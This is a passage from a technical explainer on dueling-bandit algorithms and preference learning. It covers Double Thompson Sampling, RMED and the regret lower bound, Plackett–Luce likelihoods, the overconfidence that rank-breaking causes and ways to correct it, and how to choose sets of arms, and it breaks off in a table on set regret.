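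To choose the second arm, the algorithm draws a new probability that each rival beats A. It ignores any rival that has already beaten A with high confidence, meaning that the lower end of the rival's confidence interval is above 1/2. Neither B nor C has done so. A gets a fixed value of 1/2, and the algorithm picks the arm with the highest value. If the draws are 0.36 for B and 0.24 for C, it compares A with itself.

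This is by far the most common outcome, because a draw from Beta(28, 14) falls below 1/2 only 1.4% of the time. B can therefore enter as the first arm in about 1.4% of rounds and as the second arm in about as many, so the algorithm compares A with B in about 3% of rounds and A with itself in the rest. On the same evidence, RUCB would compare A with B every time. Double Thompson Sampling starts to exploit earlier than RUCB, but its random draws ensure that it returns to B.

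The restrictions on which arms may be chosen prevent the algorithm from getting stuck. Wu and Liu give an example with more than four arms in which arm 1 beats every rival with probability 0.501, while arm 2 always beats every rival except arm 1. In most draws arm 2 beats more rivals than arm 1 does, so without the first restriction it could remain the first choice for a very long time. The restriction excludes arm 2 once it has clearly lost to arm 1. Wu and Liu acknowledge that arm 2, the Borda winner, may be the more appropriate choice in this extreme case.

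The second restriction matters most when there is no Condorcet winner. In a cycle, every arm loses to some other arm. If X is the first arm and Z has clearly beaten it, then without the restriction Z would keep producing the highest draws, and the algorithm would repeat a duel whose result is already clear. Double Thompson Sampling can handle cycles because its target is a Copeland winner, which always exists.

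### Two bandits playing each other

In *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) tried to reuse algorithms for ordinary bandits because these are older and better understood. Their simplest method, Sparring, runs two separate copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one to pick the left arm and one to pick the right. The copy whose arm wins the duel receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0, and neither has to account for the other's choices.

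Both copies have to learn. If the right arm were always random, the left copy would maximise its average win rate and settle on the Borda winner, which is B in the four-arm matrix. The random arm would also add regret forever. When the right copy learns too, it starts to play B more often. A then becomes the better reply for the left copy, since it beats B with probability 0.51.

The same feature makes Sparring hard to analyse. Ordinary bandit algorithms often assume that an arm's average reward stays fixed, but with the weights 4, 2 and 1, B's average reward is 2/3 when the opponent plays C and 1/3 when it plays A. Ailon and colleagues worried that the two copies could become stuck together in a poor state. They conjectured in 2014 that regret would stay close to the two copies' combined regret, but could not prove it for fixed preferences. They did have a guarantee for preferences that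 change arbitrarily, provided both copies are designed for changing rewards.

Two other methods from the same paper are easier to analyse because they control how the opponent is chosen. Doubler divides time into periods that double in length. In each period, the left arm is drawn at random from the right arms of the previous period, so the right copy faces a fixed distribution of opponents. Doubler can add a factor of log T to regret. MultiSBM keeps a separate bandit for each possible left arm, and each round's right arm becomes the next round's left arm. It avoids the extra factor but needs a finite list of arms.

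All three methods assume that each arm has a utility and that the chance of one arm beating another depends on their two utilities, which rules out cyclic preferences. Sui and colleagues later developed Self-Sparring, a method related to Sparring that compares larger sets of arms.

### The lower bound

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, worked out how much regret no reasonable algorithm can avoid. By reasonable they mean that regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every preference matrix with a Condorcet winner. Such an algorithm must gather enough evidence against every arm i that is not best. Each duel between i and an arm j that beats it provides, on average,

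d(p) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

units of evidence, where p = P(i, j). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true win probability and a fair coin. It is zero when p = 1/2 and grows as the contest becomes more one-sided. The total evidence against arm i has to reach about ln T.

The logarithm arises because an algorithm that stops testing B too early risks large regret. The true matrix could instead be a second one, identical except that B is slightly better than A. After n duels between A and B, a record typical of the first matrix has a probability of roughly e^(−n d) under the second. If an algorithm stopped testing B when n d was only half of ln T, this misleading record would still appear under the second matrix with a probability of about 1/√T. The algorithm would then fail to choose B, the true winner, for about T rounds, so its expected regret would be on the order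 of √T. To avoid this, n d must reach about ln T.

An algorithm can choose the cheapest opponent for each arm it needs to rule out. Using the sum of the two shortfalls as regret, the lower bound for large T is therefore

ln T × sum over i of the smallest value of [Δ(i) + Δ(j)] / d(P(i, j)),

where i runs over the arms that are not best and j over the arms that beat i. Komiyama and colleagues define regret as half of the sum, which halves the bound.

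With the weights 4, 2 and 1 and a million rounds, ruling out B takes about 244 duels against A, and ruling out C takes about 72. The lower bound on regret is about 4.5 ln T, or 62. An algorithm could also rule out C by comparing it with B, but this would add more than five times as much regret as comparing it with A, because B and C are more closely matched and both are worse than A.

An algorithm can sometimes rule out an arm with less regret by comparing it with an arm other than the best one. Komiyama and colleagues constructed a matrix in which arm 1 beats each of the three others with probability 0.6, while those three form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9. Ruling out one of the three by comparing it with arm 1 adds about 5 ln T to the regret. Comparing it instead with the arm that beats it with probability 0.9 adds about 0.54 ln T, even though both arms in that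 duel are worse than arm 1.

Their algorithm, RMED, turns this calculation into a selection rule. For each arm, it adds up the evidence from the rivals that have won at least half of their duels against it. The arm remains a candidate while this total exceeds the smallest total by no more than ln t plus a small allowance. In the RUCB example, the totals are 0 for A, 2.5 for B and 10.2 for C, and ln 120 is 4.8. With a small allowance, the algorithm would keep A and B and stop testing C.

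RMED comes in several versions. RMED1 usually compares each candidate with the current favourite, so it reaches the lower bound exactly when, for every other arm, the best arm is the opponent that rules it out with the least regret. RMED2 instead estimates which opponent does this for each arm. Komiyama and colleagues proved that a variant called RMED2FH always reaches the bound, but it has to know T in advance. They believe RMED2 also always reaches the bound, but did not prove it.

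The table shows how the proved regret bounds grow for a fixed preference matrix. Except in the RMED2FH row, it leaves out constants that depend on how close the contests are.

| Algorithm | Main assumption | Needs T | Proved regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter with pruning | Strong transitivity, triangle inequality | Yes | N log T |
| Beat the Mean | Relaxed transitivity with known γ, triangle inequality | Yes | γ⁷ N log T |
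| RUCB, 2013 version | Condorcet winner | No | N² log T |
| RUCB, 2014 version | Condorcet winner | No | N log T |
| RMED1 | Condorcet winner | No | N log T |
| RMED2FH | Condorcet winner | Yes | The lower bound, including its constant |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Condorcet winner, no evenly matched pairs | No | N log T + N² log log T |
| Sparring | A utility for each arm | No | None for fixed preferences in 2014 |

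Knowing that the arms have a total order does not lower the bound. The theorem does not cover algorithms that make stronger assumptions, such as the Bradley–Terry model, under which a duel between B and C also provides information about how each would do against A.

The bound also describes only the long run. When Komiyama and colleagues removed the extra allowance from RMED1, its regret after ten million rounds was 100 times as high for 128 arms as for 16. A small positive allowance greatly reduced this problem. The ln T term is the same with or without the allowance, so an algorithm with the best possible constant can still do badly over practical horizons.

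### Results in simulations

Early experiments by Yue and Joachims, which simulated up to 500 arms over ten billion rounds, confirmed that transitivity matters. Under strong transitivity, the regret of both Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean grew in proportion to the number of arms, but Interleaved Filter's varied much more between runs because it depends on a random first candidate. When transitivity was relaxed to γ = 1.3, Interleaved Filter's regret grew faster than the number of arms, while Beat the Mean's did not.

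Zoghi and colleagues compared RUCB with Beat the Mean and Condorcet SAVAGE, which plays random pairs and removes an arm once another has clearly beaten it. They used 16, 32 and 64 rankers and up to 4.5 million rounds. In the long run, RUCB had between a tenth and a fifth of SAVAGE's regret, and it reached higher accuracy in about 20% of the time SAVAGE took. Beat the Mean did worse than SAVAGE.

Results for Sparring conflict. Ailon and colleagues tested it with six arms and up to 32,000 rounds, and it had the lowest regret in all 16 scenarios, but they compared it only with their own methods and the two elimination algorithms. When Komiyama and colleagues added RUCB and RMED and used matrices with up to 64 arms, Sparring did worse than both. RMED1 had less than half the regret of RUCB on every dataset except the cyclic one, where RMED2 did much better.

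Wu and Liu then tested eleven algorithms, including two versions of their own, on two five-arm matrices from Microsoft search data, averaging over 500 runs. On the matrix with a Condorcet winner, Double Thompson Sampling had clearly lower regret than RMED1, although RMED1 had nearly the best possible long-run rate. Their regret eventually grew at a similar rate, but Double Thompson Sampling reached that stage sooner. On the matrix without a Condorcet winner, a version of Double Thompson Sampling with a better tie-breaking rule had less than a tenth of the regret of CCB, an extension of RUCB to Copeland winners. Its regret also varied far less than that of a version of RMED designed for the same goal. After a million rounds, the standard deviation of its regret was 13% of the RMED version's average regret, while the RMED version's own standard deviation was almost 200% of that average.

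*Dueling Bandits* (2022) tested a revised version of MultiSBM, an older method, and found that it had about half the regret of the original, as the theory had predicted.

Double Thompson Sampling has the strongest results for a short list of arms, but a comparison on two matrices with five arms doesn't show that it is best for hundreds. All of these experiments drew the outcomes of duels from a fixed matrix, so each duel was independent of the others and preferences never changed, as the algorithms assume. The results are good evidence of how efficiently the rules use such data, but not of how well they work when users are inconsistent or their preferences change.

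### Contexts and features

The rules above keep a separate record for every pair, which is useless when the arms change from round to round. If each prompt to a language model comes with new candidate answers, the same two answers may never be compared twice. The algorithm then has to learn from features that the answers share.

The usual model gives arm i a list xᵢ of d numerical features and a utility β · xᵢ, the sum of its features weighted by unknown coefficients β. The chance of winning depends only on the difference in features:

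P(i, j) = μ(β · (xᵢ − xⱼ)).

Here μ is an increasing function with μ(0) = 1/2. If μ is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model with utilities that depend on the features. A duel under one prompt now provides information about any other duel with a similar difference in features, even under a different prompt.

To see which duels would teach it most, the algorithm keeps a matrix V. It starts with the identity matrix and adds z zᵀ after every duel, where z = xᵢ − xⱼ is the difference in features. The uncertainty of a possible new duel is

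√(zᵀ V⁻¹ z),

which is large when z points in a direction that past duels have rarely tested.

Suppose there are two features, and that 40 of the past 44 duels had a difference of (1, 0) and the other 4 had a difference of (0, 1). V then has 41 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The next prompt has answers with features A = (1, 1), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 0).

| Duel | Difference in features | Uncertainty |
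|---|---|---|
| A against B | (1, 0) | 0.16 |
| A against C | (0, 1) | 0.45 |
| B against C | (−1, 1) | 0.47 |

The maximum-informative-pair rule first discards any answer known with high confidence to be worse than another, then plays the most uncertain pair among the rest. If all three answers are still plausible, it chooses B against C. If the data rule out B, it chooses A against C. Discarding the worse answers first prevents the algorithm from repeatedly comparing two poor answers just because their features are unusual. Choosing the most uncertain pair then prevents it from repeating the difference (1, 0), which it has already estimated well.

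Deb and colleagues adapted this rule so that repeated runs choose the same pairs. Their regret bound grows like d³√T / (cρ), where c is the smallest slope of μ. The slope matters because a duel between very unequal answers gives little information about β. The logistic function's slope is 0.25 when the win probability is 1/2 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Doubling the number of features d multiplies the bound by eight, while the number of answers affects it at most through logarithmic factors.

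### Continuous ranges of options

Some choices, such as the settings of a recommendation system, have no finite list of arms. The founding paper on dueling bandits dealt with a continuous space, but it assumed that utility has a single peak that the algorithm can climb step by step. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and requires only that nearby options have similar utility and that the chance of winning is a suitable function of the difference in utility.

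The natural approach is to divide the space into regions, test each one and discard those that do badly. Average numerical rewards can be compared directly across regions, but win rates can't, because a region may have a high win rate merely because it faced weak opponents. Interleaved Filter avoids this problem by testing every arm against one candidate, and Sharma and colleagues do something similar with a fixed reference option.

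In each round, the algorithm runs many duels that compare random options from every region with the same reference option. It keeps a region if its win rate is close enough to the best win rate from the previous round, then splits that region into smaller ones and tests those. At the end of the round, a random option from the best small region becomes the new reference. Judging a region half as wide takes about four times as many duels, so discarding large regions early saves most of the work.

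Regret grows like T^((z+1)/(z+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where z measures how quickly the number of regions needed to cover the nearly optimal options rises as the regions shrink. With a million rounds and ignoring constants, this is 1,000 for z = 0 and about 31,600 for z = 2. Sharma and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when the chance of winning rises linearly with the difference in utility. In that case, regret grows no faster with pairwise feedback than with numerical rewards.

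The user must specify how steeply the chance of winning can rise with utility. If this value is too low, the algorithm's survival test becomes too strict and may discard the region that contains the best option. If it is too high, poor regions survive longer and regret increases.

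## How do several comparisons in one round change the posterior?

After each round, an algorithm that keeps a posterior updates it with the likelihood of the answer, meaning the probability of that answer under each possible set of weights. Bayes' rule is easiest to follow with two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood under hypothesis 1 / likelihood under hypothesis 2).

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. Suppose the weights of A, B and C are initially equally likely to be (4, 2, 1) or (2, 4, 1). A beats B in a duel with probability 2/3 under the first hypothesis and 1/3 under the second, so a win for A raises the odds that A is the best arm from 1:1 to 2:1.

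### The likelihood of each type of feedback

The table gives the likelihood of four kinds of answer under the Plackett–Luce model, with the likelihood ratio for (4, 2, 1) against (2, 4, 1).

| Answer | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B in a duel | θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B) | 2 |
| A wins in the set A, B, C | θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B + θ_C) | 2 |
| Ranking A, B, C | θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B + θ_C) × θ_B / (θ_B + θ_C) | 5/3 |
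| Three separate duels: A beats B, A beats C, B beats C | θ_A / (θ_A + θ_B) × θ_A / (θ_A + θ_C) × θ_B / (θ_B + θ_C) | 2 |

Separate duels are independent once the weights are fixed, so their likelihood is a product with one factor per duel. An algorithm can process them one at a time, in any order. If fifty people judge A against B separately and thirty choose A, the twenty losses cancel twenty of the wins. The remaining ten wins give odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1.

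The likelihood of a ranking is also a product, with one factor for each successive choice. For top-m feedback, the product stops after m factors. The likelihood of a winner or a ranking generally differs from the product of the likelihoods of the separate duels it implies. For example, under the first hypothesis, A wins the set with probability 4/7, or 0.571, but multiplying its probabilities of beating B and C in separate duels gives 2/3 × 4/5, or 0.533.

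The ranking A, B, C is weaker evidence for the first hypothesis than a win for A alone. B is slightly more likely to rank above C if B has a weight of 4, so seeing B above C lowers the ratio from 2 to 5/3.

All these ratios depend on the choice model. Akash and colleagues use a model in which the winner of a set is the winner of one pair drawn at random from it. Under that model, A wins the set with probability 22/45 under the first hypothesis and 15/45 under the second, so the same answer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.47.

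### Why pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence

Rank-breaking splits the ranking A, B, C into three likelihood ratios: 2 for A over B, 6/5 for A over C and 5/6 for B over C. Their product is 2, but the correct ratio is 5/3. In this example, the whole error comes from A's win over C. If a ranking places A above B and B above C, A must be above C, so the third result adds no information, yet rank-breaking still multiplies the odds by 6/5 for it. Three raters who judged the pairs separately could have produced a cycle, so for them A's win over C is new information and 2 is the right ratio.

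More generally, the comparisons in a round depend on the same momentary impressions of the arms. In the utility version of the model, a single random error in how the rater perceives A affects A's comparisons with both B and C. If the error favours A, A tends to win both.

The error from rank-breaking grows with the data. After ten rankings of A, B, C, the correct odds are (5/3)¹⁰, or about 165 to 1, but rank-breaking gives 1,024 to 1. Both favor the first hypothesis, but the probability that it is wrong is 0.6%, not the 0.1% that rank-breaking gives. An algorithm using Thompson sampling would therefore test B about a sixth as often as it should.

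Ten identical rankings are an extreme case. If the six possible orders appeared in the proportions that the first hypothesis predicts, the correct odds after ten rankings would be about 15 to 1 and the pair-by-pair odds about 25 to 1. In a small sample, the pair-by-pair odds can even favour a different hypothesis from the correct odds. After four rankings of A, B, C and three of C, B, A, the correct odds are 0.96 to 1, very slightly in favour of the second hypothesis, while the pair-by-pair odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the first.

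Spatial statisticians face the same problem when the full likelihood is unavailable and they multiply the likelihoods of pairs of measurements instead. *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes* (Cooley, Davison and Ribatet, 2009) simulated fifty sets of measurements at twenty locations. The posteriors built from pairs were far too narrow, because each measurement appeared in 19 pairs and the calculation counted each appearance as new data.

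### Why rank-breaking can still estimate the weights

Despite the overconfidence, the estimated weights still converge to the true ones with enough data. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) points out that under the Plackett–Luce model, the order of any subset of the arms in a ranking follows the same model with the same weights. A therefore appears above B in 2/3 of rankings under the first hypothesis, whichever other arms are present. The dependence between pairs affects how much the observed win rates fluctuate, but not the values they converge to.

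With winner feedback, a round gives direct information about A against B only if one of them wins. Saha and Gopalan proved that these rounds are enough. Take a sequence of sets that all contain arms i and j. The other members can vary, and the algorithm can choose them in light of earlier rounds. Let nᵢ be the number of rounds that i wins and nᵢⱼ the number that either i or j wins. For any positive integer v and any η between 0 and 1,

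P( nᵢ/nᵢⱼ − θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ) ≥ η and nᵢⱼ ≥ v ) ≤ e^(−2vη²),

and the same bound holds for errors in the other direction.

The proof uses another way to generate the same winners. It starts with a list of coin tosses prepared in advance, each of which gives i with probability θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ) and j otherwise. In each round, a separate coin toss determines whether the winner comes from this pair, which happens with probability (θᵢ + θⱼ) divided by the total weight of the set. If it does, the next toss on the list determines the winner. Otherwise, one of the other arms wins, with probability proportional to its weight.

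Independence of irrelevant alternatives guarantees that this procedure gives every arm its correct chance of winning. The other arms affect how quickly the algorithm moves down the list, but not what the list contains. The observed rate nᵢ/nᵢⱼ is therefore an average of independent coin tosses, and the bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such averages stray from their expected value.

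To estimate A's chance against B to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the bound requires 738 rounds in which A or B wins. If the only arms are A, B and C, with weights 4, 2 and 1, that takes about 861 rounds in total. If A and B are two of ten equally good arms, it takes about 3,690.

The argument fails without independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the model of Akash and colleagues, adding C to the set changes the odds of A over B, so a rate pooled over different sets would converge to a value that depends on which sets the algorithm showed.

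### When partial rankings need weights

Rank-breaking can also give biased estimates under the Plackett–Luce model itself if it uses only some of the pairs. Suppose arms A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, and raters name only the worst of the three. Each answer implies that the other two arms beat the one named. B is last with probability 30/105 and A with probability 11/105, so A wins 30 of every 41 recorded results against B. The estimated odds of A beating B are therefore about 2.7 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and more data would not correct them.

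Keeping only the comparison between first and second place causes an error in the other direction. A finishes first and C second with probability 4/21, and C finishes first and A second with probability 2/21. The recorded odds of A beating C are therefore 2 to 1, although the odds in a duel are 4 to 1.

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, build on an earlier rule for choosing pairs that are safe to use. An arm is a separator if the answer shows exactly which arms rank above it and which rank below it, with at least one below. The rule is to compare each separator with every arm below it, give all of these comparisons equal weight, and discard all other pairs.

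Their example has six arms. The rater places a first, then b, c and d as a group, then e, then f, and reveals only that b is above c among the middle three. The answer implies 13 pairwise results, but only a and e are separators. The safe pairs are a's five wins and e's win over f, so the analyst should discard the other seven. In a full ranking, every arm except the last is a separator, so all the pairs are safe. In top-m feedback, the m ranked arms are separators, except for the last arm when m = k, which has nothing below it. Every implied pair is again safe.

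Different separators can have different weights without causing bias, but the weights affect accuracy. Khetan and Oh recommend a weight of 1/(k − p) for each win by the arm in position p. In a ranking of three, each of the first arm's two wins counts for a half and the second arm's single win counts for one. In simulations with 1,024 arms, sets of 128 and top-m feedback, these weights gave the same accuracy as the full likelihood, while equal weights were slightly less accurate.

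These weights are meant for estimation, where only their relative sizes matter, but a posterior also depends on their overall scale. If we used them directly in Bayes' rule, ten rankings of A, B, C would give odds of about 13 to 1, well below the correct 165 to 1.

The main reason to break such answers into pairs is to reduce computation. If a rater reveals only which arm is in tenth place and which nine are above it, computing the exact likelihood requires summing the probabilities of all 362,880 possible orders of those nine. Rank-breaking uses only the tenth arm's wins over the arms below it. Khetan and Oh's bounds suggest that the error from rank-breaking could be larger by a factor of about p for an arm in position p. They also found that a biased method can have a smaller error than a consistent one when data are scarce, because its estimates vary less.

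### The full likelihood against the split one

Full rankings do not have this computational problem, since the likelihood of a ranking of k arms has only k − 1 factors that depend on the weights. Splitting rankings into pairs is still common in language model training. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) takes InstructGPT as its main example. People ranked several answers to each prompt, and the developers fitted the reward model to all the pairs those rankings implied.

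Zhu and colleagues assume that an answer's utility is a weighted sum of d known features and that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. They compare two estimates of the weights. One maximises the full likelihood of the rankings, and the other maximises the product of the k(k − 1)/2 pairwise likelihoods from each ranking of k answers. They prove that, as the number of rankings n grows, both estimates converge to the true weights in the directions that the data cover.

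Zhu and colleagues' error bound for the split estimate shrinks like √(d/n), while their bound for the full estimate has an extra factor of k². They attribute this factor to a loose proof, so the bounds don't show that splitting is better. They also derive the exact spread of both estimates for large n, and the full estimate has the smaller spread. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, the full estimate had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for sets of nine than for sets of four.

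The loss from splitting can be small. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, simulated 200 objects and about 5,800 rankings of three to six objects each.

| Method | Standard deviation of an estimated utility | Seconds to compute the standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 0.124 | 47.7 |
| All implied pairs | 0.131 | 0.9 |
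| Top two places only | 0.159 | 1.8 |
| Winner only | 0.220 | 0.6 |

Splitting each ranking into pairs raised the standard deviation by about 6%, whereas keeping only the winner raised it by 77%. Using the full likelihood took much longer because Han and Xu's formula for its standard deviation averages over every possible order of each set. For Hong Kong horse races with up to 14 runners, that is up to 87 billion orders, so they used only the pairs. A Bayesian posterior avoids this average because it needs only the likelihood of the order that occurred.

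Good estimates of the coefficients do not guarantee a good choice of answer. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible answers in which choosing the one with the highest estimated utility has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the dataset contains. An answer that raters have seldom compared can have an estimate far above its true utility, and this rule tends to select it. Choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence bound avoids this problem, and the shortfall then shrinks like 1/√n. However, this works only if the confidence bounds are wide enough, and naive rank-breaking makes them too narrow.

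### Correcting the uncertainty

The standard correction compares two matrices, both calculated for a single ranking. H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the true utilities, and J is the covariance of its gradient there. For a correct likelihood the two are equal. When an analyst treats dependent pairs as independent, they differ:

- The naive posterior has a variance of about H⁻¹ / n.
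- The estimate actually varies by about H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n, known as the sandwich variance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹.

When all k arms in a set are about equally good, the size of the error has a simple form. The gradient for an arm depends on how many rivals it beats. In a random ranking, that number has a variance of (k² − 1)/12. If the k − 1 duels were independent, its variance would be (k − 1)/4. The ratio is

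(k + 1) / 3,

which is 1 for a duel, 4/3 for a set of three and 11/3 for a set of ten. The 45 pairs from a ranking of ten arms are therefore worth only about 12 independent ones to this estimator, and intervals that ignore the dependence are about half as wide as they should be.

Cooley and colleagues describe two ways to correct the posterior. One is tempering, which they call a magnitude adjustment and which raises the whole pairwise likelihood to a power below 1. This power is p divided by the sum of the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J, where p is the number of free parameters. For ranked sets of equally good arms, the power is 3/(k + 1).

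With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the power is about 0.77. Ten rankings of A, B, C then give odds of about 211 to 1, much closer to the correct 165 to 1 than 1,024 to 1 is. A gap remains because tempering corrects the average error over all possible rankings, and ten identical rankings are not typical.

A single power cannot fully correct a posterior that is more overconfident about some combinations of utilities than others. The second method, a curvature adjustment, stretches the posterior by different amounts in different directions around its peak, so that its variance matches the sandwich variance. *Calibrated Bayesian inference for random fields on large irregular domains* (2025) warns that this moves every local peak except the highest, which may be inappropriate if the posterior has several peaks. Lambardi di San Miniato and Sartori (2021), in *Adjusted composite likelihood for robust Bayesian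 meta-analysis*, report that some researchers consider curvature methods more reliable in general, but others have proved that tempering is enough for certain tests.

In Han and Xu's simulations, 95% intervals computed from split rankings with the sandwich variance contained the true utility 95% of the time. Coverage fell well below 95% when they added many extra comparisons within one small group of objects, even with the full likelihood. Bandit algorithms also concentrate their comparisons on a few arms, so the result for balanced data may not carry over to them.

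For complete rankings, the simplest solution is to use the full likelihood, which needs no correction. Tempering is more useful when the exact likelihood takes too much computation or when existing software accepts only pairs.

### Computing the posterior

Updating takes a single multiplication when there are two hypotheses, but when the weights of a hundred arms are unknown, the posterior is a distribution over a hundred-dimensional space, which the algorithm must store and sample from in every round. Some methods avoid this by keeping less information. Self-Sparring, for example, keeps win counts for each arm.

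Çapan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Choice Model for Eliminating Feedback Loops*, introduced the Dirichlet–Luce model, which extends the Beta posterior for a single pair to sets of any size. They scale the weights so that they add up to 1 and start from a Dirichlet distribution, the many-armed version of the Beta, with a parameter αᵢ for each arm. After winner feedback, the posterior is proportional to

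product over arms i of θᵢ^(αᵢ + yᵢ − 1) × product over sets S of (sum of θⱼ over j in S)^(−μ(S)),

where yᵢ is the number of times arm i has won and μ(S) is the number of times the algorithm has shown set S. The model is conjugate, meaning that the posterior keeps the same form after every answer and only the counts change. A full ranking fits as well, because its likelihood is a series of wins. The ranking A, B, C counts as a win for A in the set of three and a win for B against C.

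The model also handles arms that the user has not seen. Suppose there are three arms with a uniform prior, and a user sees only A and B fifteen times, choosing A ten times and B five times. C's expected share of the weight remains 1/3. A model that counted wins without recording which arms were on display would lower it to 1/18, even though C never had a chance to win. A recommendation system based on such a model might then never show C.

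The formula is simple, but its normalizing constant is generally intractable, so Çapan and colleagues approximate the posterior with many weighted draws. After each answer, they multiply each draw's weight by the likelihood it gives to that answer, as in the example with two hypotheses. When a few draws hold most of the weight, the algorithm copies those draws, drops the others and moves the copies slightly to restore variety.

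To choose a set, their algorithm draws one sample of the weights from the posterior and shows the k arms with the highest weights. In simulations with 50 arms and sets of five, it had lower regret over 10,000 rounds than TopRank, an algorithm for ordering search results. With pairs, it had lower weak regret than Double Thompson Sampling when preferences were transitive. When there was a Condorcet winner but preferences among the other arms were cyclic, its regret was still lower on average but varied a great deal between runs. The posterior depends only on total wins and the sets shown, so it is the same whether A beats B, B beats C and C beats A or all three results are reversed, and it treats both cycles as ties.

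Another experiment varied the size of the set while the algorithm searched for the best two of 100 arms. Larger sets led to lower average regret over ten runs. Regret counted only the two arms that the algorithm ranked highest in each round, so larger sets did not benefit just from having more places to fill. The algorithm tried a manageable number of different sets, despite the enormous number possible. The simulated users followed the model exactly, so the experiment does not test whether people choose as reliably from a long list as from a short one.

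Separate weights don't help when the options form a continuous range. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that makes similar inputs likely to have similar values. Their function takes a pair of options as input, and a logistic transformation converts its output into the probability that one beats the other. Each duel therefore gives information about similar duels too. Because of the logistic transformation, the posterior has no exact formula, so they approximate it.

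The method then scores each option by its average chance of beating an opponent drawn from the whole range. The paper calls the highest-scoring option the Condorcet winner, although an average win rate is a Borda score. The Condorcet and Borda winners coincide here because the method assumes a utility for each option. In the paper's version of Thompson sampling, the first option in a duel is the one with the highest score under a function drawn from the posterior.

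González and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about the result of a duel from uncertainty about its win probability. If A and B are equally good, the result of their next duel is as unpredictable after 1,000 duels as before the first, but the win probability is by then well known, with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.016. An algorithm that explored the least predictable duels would keep repeating this one, so exploration should instead favor duels whose win probability is still uncertain.

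For large neural networks, even approximate posteriors can take too much computation. A common substitute is an ensemble of reward models trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Disagreement between the models measures uncertainty, and picking one at random resembles a draw from a posterior, though only loosely, because models with similar designs can share the same mistake. If each model trains on a random resample of the data, the resampling should also pick whole rankings, because picking individual pairs would again treat the 45 results from one ranking of ten arms as separate judgments.

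### Posteriors and significance tests on adaptive data

A bandit algorithm chooses its comparisons in light of earlier results, which might seem to bias everything that follows. It does not bias a correctly specified posterior. The probability of the entire record, given weights θ, is

product over rounds t of P(Sₜ | earlier rounds) × P(answerₜ | Sₜ, θ),

where Sₜ is the set shown in round t. The first factor describes how the algorithm chose the set. It depends on earlier answers but not on the unknown weights themselves, so it is the same under every hypothesis and cancels in Bayes' rule. Ten rankings of A, B, C give odds of 165 to 1 whether the experimenter planned ten rankings from the start or decided after each one whether to continue.

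This holds only if the choice model is right and the algorithm uses nothing relevant beyond the recorded data. If an engineer privately knows which answers are good and picks the pairs accordingly, the choice of pairs is evidence about the answers, and the first factor no longer cancels. The sandwich correction is also less well justified here than the full likelihood, because Cooley and colleagues derive it for independent repetitions of the same experiment.

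Ordinary significance tests instead measure how often a result at least as extreme would occur if there were no real difference, which depends on what the experimenter would have done after other results. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and an algorithm compares them twice, drops A if it loses both duels, and otherwise compares them two more times. A's recorded win rate averages 0 in the quarter of cases where it loses both, 3/4 in the quarter where it wins both, and 1/2 in the rest. The overall average is 0.44 instead of 0.5, because two early losses end the comparison, while two early wins are averaged with later duels. A test that treats the number of duels as fixed in advance doesn't account for this bias.

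Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021) measured the effect in *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*. They had educational experiments in mind, where researchers want to give students the best material and also publish reliable findings. They compared Double Thompson Sampling with choosing pairs uniformly at random, running 5,000 simulations for each condition with three or five arms. In some conditions all the arms were equal, and in the others the stronger arm in each pair won with probability 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. After each run, they applied a chi-squared test to every pair at the usual 0.05 threshold.

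When all the arms were equal, Double Thompson Sampling produced more false positives than uniform sampling. When the arms differed, it had less power, so the tests detected fewer of the real differences. With both three and five arms, uniform sampling needed fewer participants to reach the conventional target of 80% power. The pattern in power was the same when Saxena and colleagues drew preference matrices from the Microsoft search data. But Double Thompson Sampling had much lower regret, and in the simulations with artificial matrices it included the best arm in almost every duel.

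Part of the loss of power is deliberate, because Saxena and colleagues averaged power over all pairs, including pairs of poor arms that a bandit algorithm is designed to neglect. An experimenter who only wants to find the best arm loses little by not knowing whether the fourth is better than the fifth. The extra false positives are more serious, since they could lead a researcher to report that one teaching method beats another when the two are equally effective. Saxena and colleagues recommend uniform sampling when there are few participants and detecting differences is the priority. They also suggest that future algorithms could shift between uniform and adaptive sampling during an experiment.

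## How does an algorithm choose a set of more than two?

With 100 arms there are 4,950 possible pairs but about 75 million possible sets of five. An algorithm that kept a separate record for each set would never try most of them, so the methods below keep records for single arms or pairs and build each set from those. Larger sets yield more comparisons per round, but they also have room for more weak arms, each of which adds regret.

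### How papers count the regret of a set

Whether a paper adds up or averages the shortfalls of the arms affects which sets look cheap. With the running weights of 4, 2 and 1, the two measures give:

| Arms shown | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0 |
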